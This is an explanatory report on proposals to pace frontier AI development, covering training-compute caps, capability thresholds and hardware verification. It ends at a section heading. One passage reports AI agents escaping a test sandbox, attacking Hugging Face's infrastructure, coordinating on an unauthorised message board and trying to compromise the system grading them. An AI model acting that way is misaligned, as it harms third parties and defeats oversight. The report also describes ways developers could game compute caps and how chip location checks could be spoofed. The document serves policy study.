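# Limits on training compute, training-run structure and AI-driven AI research: could an agreement to slow AI be enforced?

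## What are companies and governments being asked to limit?

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), "pacing" means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on his own company and its rivals to do this together. An analysis of the legal risks by the law firm Holland & Knight lists three things he suggested companies could limit: the computing power they use in training, the nature and structure of their training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. He also wanted government support and, eventually, some form of coordination with China. A limit is of little use unless someone can tell whether a company is keeping it, and how easy that is to tell depends a good deal on which ingredient of an AI model the limit restricts.

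### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest cases in 2026, but Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceX also train frontier models. A model consists mainly of parameters, the many numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is one continuous process in which software uses data or tasks to adjust those numbers.

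Training begins with pretraining. The software feeds the model text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment (a "token"), and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Engineers track the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model improves. They can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

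Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader (often just another program) scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure any of this. In RL, a badly built task can also reward the wrong behaviour. Amodei attributes some safety incidents at Anthropic partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), an Argentine news report on the September essay.

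Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or do work. It uses computing power without changing the model's parameters, but it isn't easy to separate from training because the two overlap. In RL, a model has to produce attempts before they can be scored, so part of the computing in an RL run is inference. Developers also run finished models to write training data or grade other models.

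Researchers also do many small training runs to test a new design or data mixture before using it in a large one. These experiments can continue when the large run stops. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 but continued its small-scale internal research in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

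Three inputs go into all this: compute, method and research labour.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Amodei did much to persuade the industry that compute is the input that matters most. In 2017, as a researcher at OpenAI, he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which the journalist Roose describes in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*. Amodei had noticed while working on speech recognition that systems improved when engineers gave them more data, more compute and longer training. He concluded that clever solutions to individual problems were mostly a distraction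 from making models bigger, and OpenAI began to scale up its language models.

Better model designs, cleaner data and better RL tasks all raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. If a company triples its training compute while its methods become four times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold, but an inspector who counted only operations would see only the threefold increase in training compute.

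Research labour produces the methods. People choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. In AI-driven AI research, AI systems do some of this work, and their share is growing. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes the change at that company. Until 2023 staff wrote their own code. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and later they had agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) edit whole files. By mid-2026 the agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. By Anthropic's own count, its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average in 2021–2025. Code is a poor proxy for research progress, since eight times as much code need not contain eight times as many ideas, but the figure strongly suggests a large change in how the work gets done.

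Each of the limits that Holland & Knight list mainly affects one of these inputs. A cap on training compute restricts compute. Rules on the structure of training runs restrict method, or at least the part of it that shows in how a company trains its models. A limit on using AI to improve AI restricts the newest and fastest kind of labour. But the inputs can partly substitute for one another, so a company that reaches a limit on one has a strong incentive to spend more on the others.

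### From the June essay to the September proposal

Anthropic ended its June essay with a call for a slowdown. By the end of that month, Felstead (2026) had pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause the company had raised as a possibility.

In July, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A day later, when the newsletter writer thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. They wanted the industry to be able to pace itself, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

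Amodei later cited an event from the same month as one of his two reasons. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software vulnerabilities. About 1,200 agents, some 95 percent of them running that model, escaped the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Holland & Knight report that hundreds of the agents attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. The agents also tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI afterwards paused its RL training.

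The direct damage was small, as Amodei (2026) granted in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he argued that it was the wrong thing to look at. His own forecast, offered as a worry, was that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same misalignment might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, which he wrote was mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

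He called this process recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. Three months earlier, Anthropic had used the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and had written that "we are not there yet". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because his September usage was broader. It covered any AI-driven AI research in which each model helps build a better successor, and such research is "full" recursive self-improvement only when no human takes part. A limit on the broader version would affect companies' daily work, whereas a rule against only the full version would leave nearly everything they do today untouched.

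Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that outsiders can confirm that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
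3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He also tried to answer an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the time. He thought the objection was sound in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them revealed little about dangerous systems. Current models do show the relevant failures, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He acknowledged that the argument for pacing depends on companies using the time that way.

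The three limits belong to the second step. Holland & Knight describe them alongside another option, the capability checkpoint. Under a checkpoint, a model that could, for example, exploit software vulnerabilities unaided at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could develop it further. This kind of checkpoint is a capability threshold because it takes effect at a measured level of ability, however the developer reached it, whereas the three limits restrict the inputs to development.

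Amodei conceded that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express that quotes his essay. Developers can substitute one input for another without breaking the rules. A developer under a compute cap can look for more efficient methods, and one barred from using its best model for research can use a slightly older model.

He also conceded that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. In a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight, he specified "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". According to The New Indian Express, he sketched four levels of ambition for the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He also suggested an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Infobae reports that he compared this limit to the SALT treaties,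 which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and said it was at the very edge of what is possible.

### The replies and the second essay

The heads of rival companies quickly supported the call. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and promised to admit independent evaluators as well. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the call too, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a finished model would restrict none of the three inputs, and the company could still use it internally to build the next one.

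Governments were less receptive. President Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours, and said that whoever wins AI wins. China's state-run *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

Critics at home disagreed about what was wrong with the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the plan comes from the head of the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* treats the regulation itself as the problem, because established companies can bear costs that newcomers cannot.

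On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, and offered five principles for legislation. Mynavi News gives their content:

1. Developers must assess risks before they release a model and also when they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they must disclose serious incidents.
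2. Government bodies, or third parties that a government has approved, test and audit models, with power to block training, internal use or release where the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. A waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days passes before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities can stop training or deployment if they do not.

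The five principles include neither a cap on training compute nor a rule on the structure of training runs. The limit on AI-driven AI research does have a direct counterpart, the waiting period, while the fifth principle relies on capability thresholds. Amodei called the list an early outline, so he may not have given up on the other two limits. He brought them into public discussion but has not offered a worked-out proposal for either.

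### Company agreement, domestic law or treaty

A limit such as a cap on training compute can take three legal forms, and the form determines whom it binds and who can demand evidence. If companies agree on the cap among themselves, each has to persuade the others that it is staying below it. If a legislature enacts the cap, a regulator can demand records and punish a company that falsifies them. If states agree on the cap, each government needs to be convinced that data centres in the other countries comply.

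An agreement among companies doesn't require legislation, but it binds only those that sign, and competition law may prohibit it. Companies could instead make similar commitments individually, which are easier to make than a contract but also easier to abandon. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers individually adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, though he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

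In a passage of his September essay that The American Conservative reproduces, Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier developers the most effective method of pacing because it would also bind companies unwilling to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require pacing with little setup time. If that is right, lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than lack of preparation. Some legislators want to go much further than pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports on a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. Amodei wants any federal act to set minimum requirements that states may exceed in most areas, and thezvi agrees. But thezvi doubts that risk reports will constrain a company that sets out to satisfy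 only the letter of the law.

The argument for an agreement among states is that a national law does not bind developers abroad. Such an agreement would have to cover governments that distrust one another. Amodei wants the United States to pursue one with China while keeping the export controls that deny China advanced chips. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would not limit what either country trains.

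## How much would a cap on training compute slow AI progress?

A cap on training compute would slow frontier developers without stopping them, because their researchers would keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. The size of the slowdown depends on how fast those improvements come and how much compute the researchers need to find them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI needs a great deal of compute and that the chips come from a narrow supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain AI development some leverage. Compute is still the obvious input to start with, because ideas for better training methods have no supply chain to restrict.

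### What a cap would have to count

A cap could apply to each training run, to all the compute a company spends on research, or to the yearly growth of either.

The simplest limit seems to be a ceiling on each training run, say 10²⁷ FLOP. An inspector can calculate the compute used in pretraining from the size of the model and the amount of training text, at six FLOP per parameter per token. RL compute is harder to count. Generating an attempt takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for every token the model writes, so if the software discards most attempts, a count based only on parameter updates will miss most of the compute. A developer could also stop just below the ceiling and start a "new" run from the same model's parameters. The ceiling would therefore restrict very little unless the count included every later stage of a model's training.

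An inspector must also decide whether to count compute used on other models. A developer may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one (synthetic data), or train the smaller one to imitate the large one's outputs (distillation). Suppose a company used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a large model before the ceiling took effect, and now distils it into a model that takes only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the inspector counts only the smaller figure, the new model passes easily, although much of its ability comes from a run that would now break the rules. If the inspector adds the large model's compute, no model distilled from it can ever pass. That is harsh, but it is probably the only consistent way to apply a per-run ceiling.

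Failed runs are easier to handle. Unless the developer restarts from a saved copy of one, they contribute nothing to the finished model's parameters, so an inspector enforcing a per-run ceiling can ignore them.

A cap on a company's total research compute has to include failed runs and small experiments, because researchers learn from both. It removes the incentive to split a large run into several small ones, but someone has to separate research from customer service, and the same chips may do both in a single day. A narrower cap would be even harder to apply. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the compute limit that Amodei considered in his November essay would cover the computing power that companies devote to expanding AI capabilities. That wording would give a company an incentive to label its work as safety research. Some work would be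 hard to label even for an honest company, since one RL run can make a model both a better programmer and a more honest assistant.

A ceiling on yearly growth requires all of this counting plus a baseline, and companies that expected the ceiling would have a reason to use as much compute as they could in the baseline year. It would also preserve existing gaps between companies. If every company may double its compute each year, one that starts with four times as much as its rival can keep that fourfold lead. Leading companies might accept this more readily than a fixed ceiling.

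### Effective compute under a cap

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their yearly growth factors also multiply. Suppose that without a cap, training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold.

Both figures are reasonable, though neither is firm. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. That is a little under fivefold a year over about four and a half years, although it includes capacity for serving customers as well as for training. *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) found a similar rate for training itself. For efficiency, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance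 halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly threefold a year. The range was wide, from five months to 14, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

Without a cap, training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If a fixed ceiling freezes training compute, effective compute grows threefold a year, from efficiency gains alone.

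This does not mean that progress falls to a fifth of its former speed. Each step up in capability requires multiplicatively more compute, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains, so going from 1 to 10 units of effective compute buys roughly the same improvement as going from 10 to 100. The right comparison is therefore between logarithms:

log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.41

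Under the cap, the developer advances at about 40 percent of its former rate, so what used to be a year's progress takes about two and a half years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, the rate is log 6 ÷ log 30, or about 53 percent, and a year's progress takes slightly under two years. A ceiling that let compute double every year would slow progress much less, as this table of yearly growth in effective compute shows. The percentages give the speed of progress relative to no cap.

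| Yearly efficiency gain | No cap | Compute may double each year | Compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 6× (66%) | 3× (41%) |
| 6× | 30× | 12× (73%) | 6× (53%) |

The same arithmetic applies to the delay from a one-off cut. If training compute grows 15-fold a year, losing half of it would set a developer back about three months (log 2 ÷ log 15 of a year), and losing nine-tenths would set it back about ten months. ChinaTalk makes the general point that companies lose less ground than one might expect when they give up a large share of their compute. So freezing compute for several years would slow a company far more than halving it once and then letting it grow again.

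Scher (2025) estimated much faster efficiency gains in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He tracked the smallest amount of training compute that models from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach each level of benchmark performance. That amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the results. He called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

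If a rate like that held, a fixed cap would not keep any particular capability out of reach for long. If a dangerous ability now takes 100 times the training compute that the cap allows, and efficiency grows threefold a year, developers could reach it under the cap in a little over four years. They would need about 20 months if efficiency grew 16-fold a year, and less than 14 months if it grew 60-fold.

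But putting 16 or 60 into the table above would be a mistake, because Scher's figures include gains from catching up, which is easier than leading. A developer that trails the leader can copy the leader's proven methods and train on its models' outputs. If every frontier developer kept to the cap, none of them would have a larger model to copy. The catch-up rate matters most where someone has already exceeded the cap, either before it took effect or in a country that ignores it.

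### Does better efficiency itself need compute?

The calculation so far assumes that researchers keep improving their methods at the same rate after the cap takes effect. They find those improvements by running experiments, which use compute.

Epoch AI (2025), in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of this went into the final training runs of models it released. The exact split is uncertain because Epoch worked partly from press reports, and the estimate covers only one company in one year. If it is even roughly right, the choice between a per-run ceiling and a company-wide one matters a great deal. A per-run ceiling would leave most research computing unrestricted, and the company could move compute from its large runs into experiments. If that raised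 the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to fourfold, progress would continue at 51 percent of the uncapped rate instead of 41 percent. Under a company-wide ceiling, experiments and final runs would compete for the same allowance. If the efficiency gain fell to twofold as a result, the rate would drop to 26 percent.

Nobody knows how far extra research labour can make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, compute and labour substituted for each other easily. When they changed the model to allow for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, labour was of little use without more compute. The same data support both versions, and which one is right determines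 whether a company-wide ceiling would slow research on methods severely or hardly at all.

There is also evidence that some improvements help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the past decade's main innovations and could explain only a small part of the efficiency gain that earlier work had measured. Most of the rest seems to have come from changes whose advantage grows with compute, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. If future improvements are like the transformer, a developer held to a fixed scale will get less than threefold a year from them, and the 41 percent in the table is too high.

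AI-driven AI research, by contrast, would weaken the effect of a cap, because it adds research labour very quickly. According to the Spanish-language technology outlet Diario TI, the independent evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's rate of capability progress had nearly doubled in a year, mainly because the company was using its own AI. Diario TI adds that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Suppose the doubling translates directly into effective compute while training compute still grows fivefold a year. Effective compute would then grow 225-fold a year, with better methods accounting for 45-fold of that. If training compute were frozen, the company would still advance about 1.4 times as fast as it did before the speed-up. This translation is crude, since a rate of capability progress is not the same as growth in effective compute, but it gives a reason to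 doubt that a per-run ceiling could do much by itself once AI systems do most of the research.

### Why training compute has become a weaker guide to capability

Around 2020, a developer's pretraining compute was a fairly good guide to how capable its model would be. Reinforcement learning and reasoning have since made it a less reliable guide.

OpenAI's own figures illustrate this best. In November 2026, when Pachocki proposed his common limits, he also published the company's log-perplexity scores, which are another way of expressing pretraining loss. They measure how well each model, before any RL, predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, and lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although the models are almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was plainly more capable. He concludes that,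 apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. A cap on pretraining compute in those years would have left most of that progress unaffected.

A ceiling that also counted RL would have caught more of it. But while pretraining compute roughly predicts how much capability a model gains, RL compute does not, because the gain depends so much on the quality of the tasks and the grader. Two developers could use the same number of FLOP and end up with very different models.

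Reasoning at the time of use is a bigger problem for a cap. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it generally does better on hard problems when it writes more of them. These steps are inference, so they add nothing to training compute. Neither does software that lets a model use tools or divides a job among many copies of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the capabilities and risks of AI systems come increasingly from this surrounding software and from the computing power used to run them. They conclude that the law should regulate the large companies that build the systems rather than single out models by their characteristics. Under a cap, a developer could keep every training run below the ceiling and still offer (or use internally) a much more capable system by spending more on each answer.

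Pretraining may be regaining some of its importance. OpenAI's scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and thezvi describes the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the score curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of test data is small. We also can't tell from the curve how much of the recent gain came from more compute rather than better methods. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Pachocki has said that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's 2026 models, so better methods account for at least some of the gain.

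### Compute thresholds already in law

Several laws already use amounts of training compute, but as triggers for extra duties. None of them forbids a run of any size.

The lowest figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the European Union's AI Act. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds this threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and then has to evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, the total includes compute used for pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

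California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts any later fine-tuning and RL as well as the original run. Developers of models above it must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, at about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be just above the threshold in both states.

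*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends such thresholds as one of the best current options for identifying potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. That argument works well for triggers but much less well for ceilings. When a trigger catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork. A ceiling at the same level would ban the harmless model and still allow a dangerous one that needed slightly less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has drafted an international agreement that includes ceilings.

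Even as triggers, compute thresholds go out of date. With efficiency growing threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the European threshold as well as the American ones. Legislators can lower the threshold, but then it covers more and more companies, many of them small. To prevent that, Anthropic has proposed a legal framework that would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. The company also wants the criteria reviewed at least once a year, and an eventual move from compute to capability thresholds, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regular updates are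 an easy fix.

### Capability thresholds instead of caps

In his November essay, Amodei considered a legal limit on compute but preferred the capability thresholds in his fifth principle. A qualified agency would set these thresholds, and Diario TI notes that he proposed no values for them.

OpenAI agrees on the basic approach. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's essay, proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. Outside the companies, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for thresholds for the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed one,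 the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research.

The case for capability thresholds is that they avoid nearly all the problems with a compute cap. A model that can break into computer networks unaided is worrying regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A threshold based on that ability doesn't loosen as methods improve, and it covers gains from RL and from reasoning, provided testers let the model reason at length. It also rewards safety work, because a developer that can show adequate safeguards may continue, whereas one under a fixed cap gains nothing by being careful. AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, and a compute cap is at best an indirect way to do that.

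The main objection is that a developer can't test a model before training it, though it knows beforehand how much compute the run will use. By the time evaluators find that a model has crossed the threshold, someone could steal it, or its developer could be using it internally. Testing is also risky, because agents can escape from it, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July did during an evaluation of an unreleased model. Amodei's rule is supposed to block training as well as deployment, but it's hard to see how a regulator could block a training run based on tests of the model it produces.

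Developers could answer part of this by testing saved copies of a model at intervals during the run. They could also forecast the pretraining loss before a run starts, which is much of the appeal of OpenAI's proposal to base common limits on perplexity. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on perplexity would automatically account for those gains.

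The weak point is predicting what a model can do from its score. Hindustan Times gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with sharp improvements in cybersecurity and mathematics once scores fell below 0.80. At around 0.76, models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics consistently. OpenAI could match these abilities to scores only afterwards. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. A regulator who wanted to stop just short of a dangerous ability would have to guess the score at which it would appear.

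Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, and companies calculate it on different data and split text into tokens differently. Pachocki acknowledges that this makes scores hard to compare across companies. Testing abilities directly is also difficult. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. That seems too strong for specific skills, such as exploiting a known set of software vulnerabilities, but it is a fair warning about any single number for overall capability. A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, because better prompts or more time to reason may bring out an ability that the testers missed.

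Compute thresholds and capability thresholds could work together. A regulator could use a run's planned compute, which the developer knows in advance, to decide whether the run needs testing at intervals, and then use the test results to decide whether it may continue. The compute threshold would remain a trigger, as it is in European and Californian law, and setting it wrong by a factor of a few would do much less damage than the same error in a ceiling.

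## Can a cap on training compute be verified?

Any rule based on training compute, whether it sets a cap or only triggers testing, works only if someone can check how much compute a developer has used. An outsider can't work that out from a finished model, so verification has to start with the hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects.

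A verifier has to find the chips, establish what the known ones are being used for, and gain confidence that nobody has a large stock hidden elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that a cheater needs to get past only one check and will choose the weakest. The strength of that check depends largely on how low the cap is.

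### How many chips does a forbidden run need?

Several studies measure computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. Its peak speed is nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a real training run it might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip contributes:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

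So a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s, and a run of 10²⁴ needs about 290.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set a ceiling on training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest is in the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The power figures below use the paper's estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW).

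| Training compute | Where the figure appears | H100s for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ceiling in two of the proposals | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting threshold in California and New York | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Ceiling in one proposal; European threshold | 2,900 | 2.9 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceiling in MIRI's draft | 290 | 0.3 MW |

Newer chips lower these numbers. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 racks is more than twice as fast as an H100, so fewer than 13,000 of these newer chips could do the 10²⁶ run.

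Patience lowers the numbers too. Normally it makes no sense to train for years, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake the slow run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a simple formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in methods + growth in spending)

Each term is a continuous yearly growth rate. At recent rates (1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold a year), the answer is about four and a half months. Under a strict agreement that held growth to 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, it would be about two years. In two years, fewer than 4,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. So the more an agreement slows progress, the smaller the hidden cluster a cheat needs, though the cheat would have to keep it secret for much longer.

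### Finding the chips

The supply chain is the most promising place to start. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines. Inspectors at these few plants could record each new AI chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. The owner would have to report any later sale, move or disposal.

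That would cover new chips, but millions are already in use. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has identified the facilities that hold only about 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If one owner had all of those and each was as fast as an H100, that owner could do more than 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. The missing chips almost certainly have many owners, but a registry that started without them couldn't rule out a hidden cluster.

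Smuggling adds to the gap. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. If the chips were comparable to H100s, that is enough for about 15 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Inspectors can check declared chip stocks by visiting data centres, counting the chips, looking for signs of tampering and installing cameras to show that no chips are removed. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, says governments could start doing this almost immediately with current technology. These inspections reveal few trade secrets, since inspectors can count chips without seeing code or data. The obstacle is access, which a regulator can demand from a domestic company but a foreign government may refuse.

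Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow this down to a general area. But anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location by answering from another computer, and MIRI warns that the security on current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it.

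The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is considering, would require chip tracking. It permits facility inspections, company attestations and location signals (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says the company privately told him it could implement them, though it put nothing in writing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed.

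Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law, it will do little to help verify a cap on training compute. It covers chips that leave the United States, so it wouldn't help anyone count those in American data centres. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal background, also makes the sensible point that the version a House committee passed in March requires only "periodic" audits, and an operator who can predict an audit can move chips beforehand.

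### Establishing what known chips are doing

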